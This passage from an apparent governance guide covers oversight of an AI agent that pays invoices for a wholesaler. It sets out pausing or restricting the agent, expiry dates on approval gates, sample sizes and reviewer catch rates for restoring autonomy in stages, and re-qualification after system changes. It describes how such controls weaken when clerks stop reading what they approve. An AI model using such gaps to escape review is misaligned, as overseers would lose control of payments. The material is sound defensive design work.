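2. **Rule out unacceptable options.** Drop any option that breaks the law, violates someone's rights or risks a loss the company can't survive. Hard limits may make some of these options acceptable.
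3. **Pause the agent or restrict it the same day.** The choice follows the same test as in triage, but it should also count harm to people outside the company.
4. **Replace the guesses.** Within a month, measure the catch rate with planted invoices, count the errors in a carefully checked sample and record the late payments. Then recalculate.
5. **Choose the lasting remedy.** Take the cheapest acceptable option, including combinations, and remove any permission that the agent doesn't need.
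6. **Give every temporary measure an expiry date.** On that date the agent pauses unless the owner renews the measure in writing with new figures.

Without the last rule, a temporary approval gate may stay in place for years after the clerks have stopped reading the payments they approve. If the agent pauses by default, forgetting the date causes delays rather than unreviewed payments.

The owner also needs to know when the clerks are falling behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait. If reviewers can't keep up, the company should add more of them or pause its less important agents.

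### Restoring autonomy

A month without incident behind the approval gate isn't enough to justify removing it. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 items without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%, a quarter of the wholesaler's present rate. The agent processes that many payments in six working days.

The test result depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If clerks who catch 60% of errors find none in 2,995 payments, the true error rate could still be 0.17%. If they catch only 13.6%, it could be 0.74%, nearly twice the rate that led the company to restrict the agent. The wholesaler should therefore give experienced staff enough time to check the test payments, and later compare the payments with suppliers' own statements. At six minutes per payment, the first check costs about €15,000. The sample also has to include many suppliers,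 because the company would learn little more from 1,000 invoices on one supplier's template than from a few dozen.

The organisation should restore the agent's autonomy for one group of payments at a time. The agent might first pay amounts under €500 to suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for a year. Passing a test on those payments doesn't show how the agent handles new suppliers, so payments to new suppliers still need human approval until the agent passes a separate test on them.

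Anthropic lifted a pause of its own in this way in 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had paused some of the riskier environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. After several weeks, it resumed most of this training with new monitoring, but kept some environments paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

The permission to act alone should lapse when the system changes. Lonkar would require the system to qualify again after a change to the model, the prompt, the validation rules or the risk threshold, and wants companies to be able to return to the last version that passed. The wholesaler should also keep checking a random 100 of the unreviewed payments each month, which takes ten hours and costs €500. If the sample turns up a serious error, the owner restores human approval for that group of payments the same day.
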